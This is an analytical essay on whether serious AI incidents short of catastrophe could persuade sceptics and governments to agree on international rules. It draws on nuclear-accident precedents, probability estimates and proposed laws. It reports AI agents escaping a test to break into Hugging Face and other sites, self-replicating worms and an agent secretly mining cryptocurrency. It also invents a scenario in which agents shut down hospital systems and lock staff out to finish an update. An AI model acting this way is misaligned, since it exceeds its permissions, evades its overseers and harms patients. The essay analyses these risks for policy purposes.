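Thirty-six experts from 12 countries met in London in December 2025 to discuss serious AI incidents. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, most of them wanted common global practices. A model developed in one country can run on computers in a second and cause an incident in a third, and companies can exploit the country with the weakest rules. Other participants replied that countries differ in how much risk they accept and how much their institutions can do. The Future Society, which organised the meeting, recommends systems that can exchange information without requiring identical laws.

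Sceptics can point out that states already deal with much cross-border harm without special rules for AI. Police forces cooperate under the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and the EU can fine foreign companies that sell AI there. An incident supports the fourth level only if such tools would have failed. Crossing a border is also very easy on the internet. OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites, but Australia and the United States are close allies with working courts.

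The intrusion into Hugging Face is weak evidence on this point because both companies are based in the United States, so American police and courts could reach everyone responsible.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted a procedure that governments could follow while an incident was still unfolding. An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
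2. The AI system belongs to a field that the scheme covers.
3. One of three emergencies has occurred. An AI system has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, somebody has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or a developer cannot confirm that it is able to stop its system.
4. The incident is part of a pattern, in which case the assessor adds up the harm from the related incidents.
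5. The harm is severe or catastrophic, which are the top two levels of a five-level scale.
6. The harm has reached more than one country, or is spreading in a way that requires action abroad.
7. Some of the harm is permanent and has consequences for other countries.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other developers' systems may share.

An incident that meets the third, fifth or seventh criterion leads to an international response, which Gomez and colleagues call escalation. Meeting the sixth can lead to escalation or an alert, and meeting the eighth can lead only to an alert, which is used to share information or offer help. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases.

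| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Escalate | Severity |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, 2026 | Escalate | Harm in a dozen countries |
| Psychological harm from chatbots, from 2025 | Escalate | Harm across borders, including deaths |
| Russian influence campaign, 2024–26 | Escalate | Combined severity of linked incidents |
| Russian effort to put propaganda into AI training data, from 2024 | Escalate | Severity |
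| Exposed database at Moltbook, a site for AI agents, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent's attack on a matplotlib volunteer, 2026 | Alert | Could be serious if repeated widely |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, 2025 | None | No confirmed role for AI |
| School shooting in Canada, 2026 | None | AI not a cause |
| Israeli military targeting systems, reported in 2024 | None | Military use |

The criteria worked best for single events that were severe in themselves and in which AI's role was identifiable. Even then, the result could depend on one company's account, as it did on Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign.

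Of the ten cases, Gomez and colleagues gave the highest severity score to the Israeli army's reported use of AI systems to help select targets in Gaza, with a list of 37,000 people and about 20 seconds of human review for each. The army disputes this account. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because it was military, although their second criterion excludes no field, so it led to no response. They suggest that assessors could at least refer such cases to another body.

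The ricin case was discarded at the first criterion, but the third would have required immediate escalation if it had been confirmed that AI helped make the poison. Gomez and colleagues say to keep a case open while the evidence is incomplete, so discarding this one seems to have been a mistake even by their own rules.

The Canadian case was left out for a different reason. OpenAI's systems had flagged the future attacker's violent conversations, and the company closed the account. It did not alert the police because the conversations fell short of its internal standard for a credible and imminent threat. The scheme has no clear place for a case in which AI was a missed chance to detect the danger and not a cause of it.

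Severity was hardest to judge where the harm was psychological. The paper says in one place that the Grok images qualified on severity when counted together. Elsewhere it says that neither the images nor the chatbot cases reached level four, and that both escalated only because the harm crossed borders. A summary at the end puts the chatbot cases at level four. If one team can give the same case two scores, advocates and sceptics could easily disagree about it too. The scale was built around countable harms and makes no adjustment for child victims.

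The chatbot cases also have no beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harm on that scale would always cross borders, so governments would have to treat it as a permanent emergency. Gomez and colleagues would instead look for an abnormal rise in cases, as banks do with fraud. The estimate is also weak evidence that chatbots cause harm, because some of any 800 million people would show such signs in a given week without a chatbot.

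The sixth criterion is too easy to meet as written, because confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation however small the harm is. An AI-assisted scam that cost one person in France and another in Belgium a few hundred euros would qualify. Damage across borders is a good reason for countries to work together only if the damage is also large or likely to spread.

Waiting for confirmed harm creates the opposite problem. A developer may see that somebody has stolen a model's weights, but it will rarely see the injuries that follow, and in California and New York the theft becomes reportable only when somebody dies or gets hurt. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that by then it may be too late to contain the damage. AI developers could not see the Russian campaign either, because it took intelligence agencies and journalists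 to find the connection between its parts.

The ten cases end in February 2026. How the criteria apply to the intrusion into Hugging Face depends on the date. From 9 July, when an agent reached the internet, until 19 July, when staff found the stolen credentials, OpenAI could not have confirmed that it could stop its agents, because it did not know what they were doing. That would meet the third criterion, but only OpenAI could have reported it, and it did not know there was anything to report. Once it did know, the likely result was an alert, because the damage was limited and other developers' systems turned out to have similar weaknesses.

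### Three nuclear accidents

Three famous nuclear power accidents provide a rough test of both features, because they differed in how much harm they did and where. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares what followed each.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a cooling failure and operator errors. It released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators changed their approach to operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering safety reviews on request, but no treaty followed.

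A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled many more later, while fallout contaminated land and food in much of Europe. The Soviet government kept quiet until Swedish instruments detected the radiation, and it did not give a full account until August. By the end of September, states had adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to warn others of a nuclear accident if its radiation may cross a border and affect their safety. The other sets out how countries request and provide help.

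The March 2011 accident at Fukushima received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, but the radiation that reached other countries was mostly too low to threaten health. IAEA member states agreed on a nonbinding action plan.

At first sight, only one of the three accidents led to treaties, the one that caused severe harm abroad. Three Mile Island also shows that domestic reform doesn't require severe harm, since people were afraid of what the reactor could have done. The accident raised their estimate of L in the formula without causing a large loss.

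But three accidents are too few to isolate the effect of borders, because the accidents also differed in many other ways. The IAEA had existed since 1957, so its existence alone cannot explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties, but it does help explain how quickly states agreed to them. The Option Space doubts that states could have moved so fast without a body that both sides in the Cold War already belonged to. By comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even with an accelerated process.

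In 1984 and 1985, the IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents, and negotiators could turn these into treaties. Mikhail Gorbachev's new policy of openness made Soviet cooperation easier.

Chernobyl also showed that international law gave Moscow no clear duty to warn its neighbours. States had fixed this by 2011, but they had not settled whether to bind one another to safety standards, which could require expensive work on existing reactors. The earthquake and tsunami also gave governments elsewhere a reason to treat Fukushima as a problem for coasts like Japan's, much as a sceptic can blame an AI incident on one careless firm.

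Damage across borders therefore probably mattered most because it showed that a specific rule was missing, a duty to warn other countries. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both accept that duty. The conventions of 1986 left each country free to decide whether to build reactors and how safe to make them. They gave nobody the power to inspect a plant and did not establish who should pay for damage abroad. The damage did not settle the larger dispute over nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Italy soon closed its last plants, while France kept building.

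In 1994 states adopted a binding convention on nuclear safety, but it relied on countries reviewing one another's reports and carried no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed strengthening it so that older plants would also have to meet higher standards. A conference in February 2015 adopted a non-binding declaration instead. States did not agree to strict international control of reactor safety even after two disasters with the highest severity rating, with an established agency in place and the causes undisputed.

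### When an accident looks like an attack

Damage abroad can also make agreement harder, because the victims may suspect that somebody intended it and treat its severity as evidence that a hostile state was responsible.

If an American company's agent broke into computers in China, Chinese officials might think, before they knew what it had done, that there was a 20% chance the break-in was deliberate. They might also think that a deliberate attack would hit something as important as a power grid half of the time, and an accident only 5% of the time. If they then learned that a city had lost power, the probability they gave to an attack would rise from 20% to about 71%, because an attack is ten times as likely as an accident to cause that kind of damage. Americans would have seen the same blackout in Ohio as an accident by an American firm.

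The company's records could clear this up, but US officials might refuse to hand them over, and Chinese officials could take the refusal as a sign of guilt. US officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese agent. The Option Space argues that suspicion between the two countries and the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 hindered the kind of fast technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl.

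States can agree on a rule even while they accuse each other over the incident that prompted it. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The United States called it a massacre. The Soviet Union said the airliner had been spying, and it secretly kept the flight recorders, which Russia handed over only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Yet in May 1984, although they had not agreed on why the airliner was there, states agreed to amend the main treaty on civil aviation to require countries to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment did not come into force until 1998.

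Chernobyl caused less suspicion of this kind because the Soviet Union suffered the worst damage. Nobody had reason to think that the Soviet government had contaminated Ukraine and Belarus to hurt Sweden. Similarly, an AI accident that badly damaged both the developer's own country and a rival would be much harder to mistake for an attack.

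## Whether an incident short of catastrophe could have all six features

The table scores six kinds of incident on the six features. "Yes" means an incident of that kind would usually have the feature, "partly" means it would have the feature only to a limited degree or in favourable circumstances, and "no" means it would usually lack it. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move several of them by one step.

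| Kind of incident | Attribution | Counterfactual contribution | Spontaneous origin | Independent verification | Damage across borders | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Escaped test | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| AI-assisted pandemic | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI-run attack on infrastructure | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
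| Simultaneous failure of one widely used model | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Agent that spreads and sustains itself | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Adding up each row would be misleading, because one missing feature can leave open an alternative explanation that limits how much the whole incident persuades a sceptic.

### Reasons for the scores

A laboratory demonstration harms nobody, so it cannot be a case of AI contributing to harm, but other people can repeat it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) describes tests in which AI agents broke into vulnerable machines, copied their own weights onto them and started working copies that could continue the attack. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such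 agents than about AI spreading by itself. A sceptic can therefore accept the result and ask for better policing.

A test that escapes its environment has real victims. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, two companies' records showed what the agents had done, and nothing like it would have happened without AI. But people had told the agents to hack something, the developer set the terms of the inquiry, and nobody reported an injury.

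A pandemic would be severe and would cross borders, but it does badly on almost every other feature. COVID-19 killed enough people to count as a catastrophe here, so the incident would have to be a much smaller outbreak. Investigators would struggle to trace it to a laboratory, let alone to a chatbot. It also would not be spontaneous if somebody had made the pathogen deliberately. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical case in which AI companies reply that the real risk was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

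Some of the evidence on attacks against infrastructure now comes from governments. On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. According to the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, such agents exploit easily guessed passwords and known flaws, and switch to another known method when a defence stops them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Swiss cyber chief* that two days later the centre's director counted five cases. Three were against operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major outage. The attackers' identity was still unclear.

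People have also done this kind of damage without AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and in 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to stop supplying fuel to the south-eastern United States.

Early reports can also exaggerate an agent's independence. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, an extortion attack in which an AI agent encrypted more than 1,300 records and wrote the ransom note. Some journalists wrote that no human had overseen the attack. Sysdig then explained that a person had chosen the victim and supplied the servers and a login stolen in an earlier break-in, as Сизов (2026) recounts in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*.

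The simultaneous failure of a widely used model would score well on the six features, even without an attack. The nearest precedent is from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. The cause was clear within hours because victims all over the world had the same software. If a bad update to an AI model did similar damage, a sceptic could reasonably call it another software outage. The incident would show that too many people depended on one product, which is a different danger from agents acting against people's wishes.

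An agent that spreads and sustains itself is still hypothetical. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes this kind of spread from breaking into systems and breaking out of containment, both of which have happened. But one research team has built a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that runs open-weight models on the computers it infects. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to a model.

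Such an agent would leave copies of itself on victims' machines, so investigators in many countries could study the same evidence, though they might still be unable to tell whether somebody had released it on purpose. The period in which the agent was alarming but still removable might also be short. An agent that nobody could remove would be a lasting loss of control, and so a catastrophe. At level four of the five-level scale in IST's *Q&A* (2026), a system may already be hiding its actions and working against its safeguards.

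### The criteria of MIRI's researchers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a similar exercise in 2026, listing eight criteria for a warning shot to lead to effective action against superintelligence. The event has to be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, surprise people, appear to have been caused by AI, and turn people against further AI development. A suitable policy also has to be ready. They graded several scenarios as pass, uncertain or fail on every criterion except policy readiness, which they left out because it depends little on the event itself.

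Two of their scenarios, pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, are also in the table above. They reach much the same view on pandemics, calling attribution the first major problem. They are more hopeful about attributing attacks on infrastructure, partly because an agent's speed can reveal that it is an AI and partly because they consider it practically certain that the next attackers will use AI. If they are right that the next attackers will use AI, though, finding AI in an attack will be weak evidence that AI made a difference.

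Their criterion for attribution is also easier to meet, because people only have to believe that AI was responsible. A false belief might be enough to win a vote, but it would be a poor basis for agreement between opponents. Sceptics would have good reason to check the claim, and if they found that AI had been wrongly blamed, they would trust the next report less.

MIRI's researchers have no separate criteria for spontaneous origin, independent verification or damage across borders, but they notice a problem that none of the six features covers. An army that sees AI win battles will probably want more of it, so a military demonstration could convince everyone of AI's power and still speed up its development. They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. They left incidents involving fully autonomous rogue AI for later work, although these have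 some of the best scores in the table.

### Conflicts between the features

Routine work, where harm is most likely to be spontaneous, usually doesn't leave the good records that tests do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that outside researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on at least 12 more websites. The researchers could find them only because the agents had written on publicly readable pages. Companies could log ordinary use as thoroughly as tests, but many customers would object to a permanent record of their work.

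Severe damage can destroy evidence. A power cut may stop the computers that were recording what happened, and staff who are trying to keep patients alive will restart a frozen machine without first copying its memory. Governments may also have to respond before they know the cause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* points out that international law sets no fixed line at which an attack short of war becomes a crisis. The decision is political and depends on the scale of the attack and the importance of the target, as well as confidence in who did it.

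Severe incidents can also attract false claims of responsibility. According to the security firm ZeroFox, a group called APT IRAN claimed joint responsibility on Telegram for the attack on Minnesota's water systems, in reply to a researcher who had disputed that Iran was involved. If an unattended AI agent had cut off a city's water, a group like this would have had the same motive to take credit, and anyone who doubted that AI had acted alone could have cited its claim.

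Damage abroad gives more countries a reason to investigate, but each may distrust the others' findings, and the evidence may end up out of reach. In 2023 a ship's anchor cut a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. The Council on Foreign Relations says the suspected ship, which was Chinese-flagged, reached Russian waters before anyone stopped it because the authorities had not agreed beforehand on what to do. A company can move or delete an AI agent's records much faster than a ship can reach another country's waters.

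### The joint probability

If each feature had a 50% chance of being present in an incident, and the features were independent, the probability of all six would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The probability of at least one such incident among n incidents is

1 − (1 − 0.016)ⁿ

which reaches 50% after about 44 incidents. By coincidence, METR's researchers have documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, as The Decoder recounts. Nobody has reported severe harm from any of them. This is only weak evidence against the 1.6% figure, because a run of 44 incidents would fail to produce a complete one half of the time.

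Whether the six features occur independently matters far more. If we know only that each feature is present in half of all incidents, the probability that an incident has all six could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

Some features have causes in common. An incident without a human attacker is usually spontaneous and usually would not have happened without AI. A product used worldwide can do damage that is both severe and international. Logs that victims store outside the developer's control help with both attribution and verification. Suppose these shared causes mean that an incident with one feature of a pair has the other 80% of the time. Each pair is then present in 40% of incidents, and all six features are present in 0.4³, or 6.4%.

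Conflicts between the features make an incident with all six less likely. Suppose that spontaneous, severe and international harm usually leaves a poor record, so that clear attribution and independent verification are both present in only 5% of incidents with the other four features.

| Assumption | Probability of all six per incident | Incidents for an even chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 1.6% | 44 |
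| Conflict over evidence only | 0.3% | about 220 |
| Shared causes only | 6.4% | about 10 |
| Shared causes and conflict over evidence | 0.8% | about 86 |

The 5% is also the easiest figure to change in advance, by making operators keep full logs and store copies elsewhere. Raising it to 20% would cut the last row from 86 incidents to about 21.

All these figures use too high a rate of severe harm, because far fewer than half of AI incidents cause it. If 1% did, the probability in the first row would fall to about 0.03%, and it would take roughly 2,200 incidents to have an even chance of one with all six features.

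### The strongest candidate

One can design an incident that avoids most of the conflicts. In this invented case, hospitals in the United States, China, Germany and Brazil use the same open-weight model to maintain their computers at night. The agents run on the hospitals' own machines. Rival countries would be less likely to use the same commercial model, and its developer would hold much of the evidence.

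One Friday the agents have to install an urgent security update by morning. The normal safeguards are on, nobody is watching, and an agent that cannot finish can report that. The update will not install while the systems that carry laboratory results and ambulance calls are running. At dozens of hospitals, agents find administrator passwords and shut those systems down. When night staff restart them, the agents shut them down again and change the passwords, which an ordinary faulty update would not do. No person ordered the shutdown or benefits from it, so a crime or a staged demonstration is a poor explanation.

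The hospitals normally record about 200 deaths over such a weekend, and this time they record 270. Chance typically moves the total by about 14 in either direction, so the excess is almost certainly real. But nobody can say which patients would otherwise have lived, and that would matter in court. In 2020, after hackers disabled systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital, an ambulance took a woman to another city and she died. Prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her. With 70 extra deaths in four countries, the evidence that the incident killed people would be much stronger for the whole group than for any one patient.

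Every hospital had been sending copies of its logs to an archive in its own country, and the surviving copies include the agents' instructions and written reasoning. American and Chinese investigators exchange complete sets and publish what each explanation predicts before running any tests. If somebody tampered with the hospitals' copies of the model, a fresh download should behave properly. If one developer's training is to blame, other developers' models should behave properly.

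Each team builds a mock hospital, and in both hospitals the agents shut down the systems in about one run in ten. Models from two other developers do so at about the same rate. The teams let sceptics design some of the conditions. The shutdowns become rarer without a deadline but still occur.

The cooperation between governments, not the research, is the least realistic part. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a Chinese counterpart to the American tests of self-copying agents and includes a scenario where an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services. Both teams evidently have the skills to check each other's results, though neither was doing so.

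### What a determined sceptic could still say

The hospital case has all six features, and a sceptic would still have several replies.

- The hospitals were careless to give an unattended agent control of systems that patients depended on. This is true, but when dozens of hospitals in four countries make the same choice, it is no longer one institution's mistake. The sceptic can still conclude that hospitals need better rules.
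- Somebody planted the behaviour during training, perhaps on a government's orders. Many Americans would suspect this of a Chinese model, and many Chinese of an American one. The results from other developers' models make it less likely, unless those developers had copied from the first.
- The investigators staged the repeat. They did, and the models may have recognised the imitation hospital as a test. But the repeat only has to support the original incident, which nobody staged.
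- The developer has fixed the problem. A retrained version might well pass every test, as one of Anthropic's newer models did after its predecessors had crossed boundaries in simulated office work.

*Will there be warning shots?* responds to the claim that a developer has fixed the problem. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and redesign the spacecraft. But AI developers retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. METR recommends one way to look for the cause, which is to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour persists. In the hospital case, the developer might have published the weights but kept the data secret, so outsiders could not run this test.

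A sceptic could also accept everything about the incident but deny that we can learn much about superintelligence from it, because the agents were clumsy and people stopped them within a weekend. *Will there be warning shots?* makes nearly the same point from the advocates' side, arguing that any AI disaster people survive will probably come from a system much less capable than the ones to fear. An incident short of catastrophe can show that agents will override people to finish a job, but it can't directly show what happens when nobody can stop them.

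If the surviving explanations together had a 3% chance of producing the same report when there is no general danger, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 33. A sceptic who started with a 5% probability of a general danger would then reach at most about 64%, and one who started at 1% would reach at most about 25%.

Real sceptics may change their estimates less than that. In a 2024 study, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The sceptics initially put the probability at about 0.1%. They expected to raise it to about 1% if evaluators found an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, which implies a likelihood ratio of 10. If AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage, they expected to raise it to only 0.25%, a ratio of 2.5.

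Those answers concern extinction, a much stronger claim than the one about general danger in the hospital case. The sceptics may also have expected such a terrible event to provoke a strong public response, making later disasters less likely. Even so, a specific ability confirmed by evaluators would have changed their views more than a large number of deaths.

### Many partial incidents

An incident with all six features is very unlikely, and many incidents with only some of them may not have the same effect. If the same doubt applies to all of these partial incidents, each additional one adds less to the advocates' case.

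Suppose a sceptic at 5% thinks that, if there is no general danger, there is still a 10% chance that AI companies habitually exaggerate and will keep producing alarming reports. Other explanations, such as a careless employee, are specific to each incident and bring the total for a single report to 25%. If reports are certain when the danger is real, the combined ratio after n reports is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/6)ⁿ)

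| Number of reports | Sceptic's belief if all doubts are separate | Sceptic's belief with the shared doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 30% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 34% |

After the third report, further reports of the same kind add little, because their combined ratio can never exceed 10. But a single report with a ratio of 4, from a source to which the shared doubt doesn't apply, would raise the sceptic's probability from 34% to 68%.

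Such sources exist. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* that agencies in Italy, Switzerland, Canada and Britain all warned of attacks by AI agents in the autumn of 2026. None of them sells AI models, but they are not entirely independent of one another. The Swiss centre says it is in constant contact with its international partners, so some of the warnings may rest on the same intelligence.

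These reports are also weak evidence that agents tend to act against their users' wishes. Criminals would adopt useful hacking tools whether or not agents had that tendency, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even a hundred such reports would add little evidence. A case from China is more relevant. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a team affiliated with the technology company Alibaba reported that an agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to. Alibaba sells AI models too, but a sceptic who thinks American companies invented the alarm to win favours in Washington would have to explain why a Chinese team reported something similar.

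Several different incidents may not combine to support one conclusion either. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points out that people fear AI for many reasons, from lost creativity to extinction, and that warnings about all of them could confuse the public. A chatbot's part in a suicide, a stolen database and an agent that deletes files are evidence of largely different problems.

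Sources also disagree about how repeated incidents affect people's attention. *Will there be warning shots?* expects each slightly worse escape attempt to be old news by the time it happens. *Warning shots a theory*, a blog post from August 2026, takes the more hopeful view that most people haven't been paying attention, and that smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion may be enough to change this. It reports that concern has grown over more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026.

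Growing used to incidents is reasonable only for someone who has already raised their estimate of the danger in response to them. A tenth break-in by an AI agent need not raise that estimate much further if the first nine raised it enough to make the tenth unsurprising. But someone who dismissed each break-in because it resembled the last has never counted any of them as evidence.

Military intelligence has often made this mistake. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses the attack on Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that waiting for an unmistakable warning is a poor way to plan. In the spring of 1973, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egyptian troops gathered at the Suez Canal again that autumn, Israeli intelligence judged that they were probably on an exercise, and most of the reserves were still at home when the attack began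 on 6 October.

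## Whether agreed facts would lead to agreed policy

Suppose the hospital shutdowns really happened, and the evidence persuaded every sceptic to accept the first four levels of agreement. Sceptics would then agree that AI agents caused the shutdowns, that the danger is general and that national law cannot contain it. They would still have to decide whether binding international rules are better than none, and the hospitals' logs would not help them decide.

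A sceptic might think there is a 20% chance that China would keep to a treaty on AI. The agents would have shut down the hospitals whether or not China would keep to one, so the report is equally probable either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the sceptic should stay at 20%. The same holds for the fear that officials would abuse an oversight body, because none of the six features depends on how a body that does not exist yet would use its powers.

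Even if everyone were certain of the danger, they might still disagree about policy. Suppose a treaty would cost 100 and the disaster 1,000, but a sceptic thinks that, because of cheating, the treaty would prevent only 5% of the loss. Even if the disaster were otherwise certain, the treaty would then save only 50, half of what it costs. An incident that raised the estimated loss to 5,000 would make the treaty worth signing, because it would then save 250, even though nobody would be any more likely to obey it than before.

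The record of other treaties is better evidence, and it is mixed. The Soviet Union ratified the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The agreement to phase out CFCs did better. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Outsiders had detected the cheating by sampling the air, and by 2019 it had largely stopped and emissions had fallen back.

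Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors could start counting AI chips in data centres at once if governments let them in. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder, partly because a state could spread one large training run over many small sites. Most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research, though they thought physical access could often make up for missing technology. But greater access makes cheating harder and stealing secrets easier, so answering sceptics' objection about one may strengthen their objection about the other.

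### Different remedies for the same facts

People who accept the same account of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face already want different things done about it.

David Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies. Constantin reports that the EU will extend strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Even this law would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates people, not companies, and the model that did most of the hacking was never on the market. Someone who favours liability can accept all the facts about the intrusion and simply ask for a wider liability law.

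Others want outsiders to inspect developers before anything goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Supporters of audits disagree about whether states should be able to set stricter rules. The bill as introduced would have barred American states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wants mandatory disclosure. Booth reports that Bores told his followers the version the legislature passed would have made OpenAI report the intrusion, while the final version left the choice to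 the company.

The AI Kill Switch Act takes a third approach. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. A company without this ability would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). One ground for an order is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

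The bill might well not have covered the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the break-in took place outside the test, but the unreleased model would still be an obstacle to coverage.

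Moran supports the bill but insists that AI should keep advancing. Other conservatives saw the bill as a threat. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) described it as letting the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". People who fear that officials will abuse power over AI evidently fear their own government too.

Some engineers would rather build better defences. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that nuclear operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee doubted that anyone could patch every hole a creative AI might find. Defenders could also use more AI, but Hugging Face's staff could not get commercial models to help them analyse the attack. One could reasonably conclude that defenders need stronger models with fewer restrictions, which is close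 to the opposite of a slowdown.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman wanted developers to slow down together, but OpenAI took some steps alone. It paused the training of its most advanced models in September, and it later delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so it has a reason to keep the pause short.

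A treaty requires more agreement than liability, audits, shutdown powers or better defences. Someone who thinks OpenAI was merely careless can support the first three. Someone who accepts that national law cannot contain the danger can still support better defences, because a country can protect its own networks without a rival's consent, but would also need confidence in the rival to support a treaty.

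### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some proposals and ignore others. He interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy, and described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people think the government should address. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A proposal has its best chance of being taken up when all three streams come together. Kingdon called these moments policy windows, and they tend to close quickly.

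An incident mostly affects the problem stream. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI said its models had carried out the attack, which is hardly enough time to write a bill from scratch. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft. The intrusion gave the sponsors a problem to attach to proposals they probably already had. That may be why the Kill Switch Act fits the intrusion so badly. The politics stream changed in November, when House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

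A treaty needs policy windows to be open in several capitals at once. If windows in Washington, Beijing and Brussels were each open a fifth of the time, independently, all three would be open together less than 1% of the time. A disaster that all three governments feared could open them together. Chernobyl had this effect on governments, and guidelines for the two conventions that followed it already existed. Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, though, because it is hard to tell that a window is open until a policy has passed.

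### What governments did after July

The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). Two weeks later it was working with companies on secret safety measures, and members of Congress called its strategy "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

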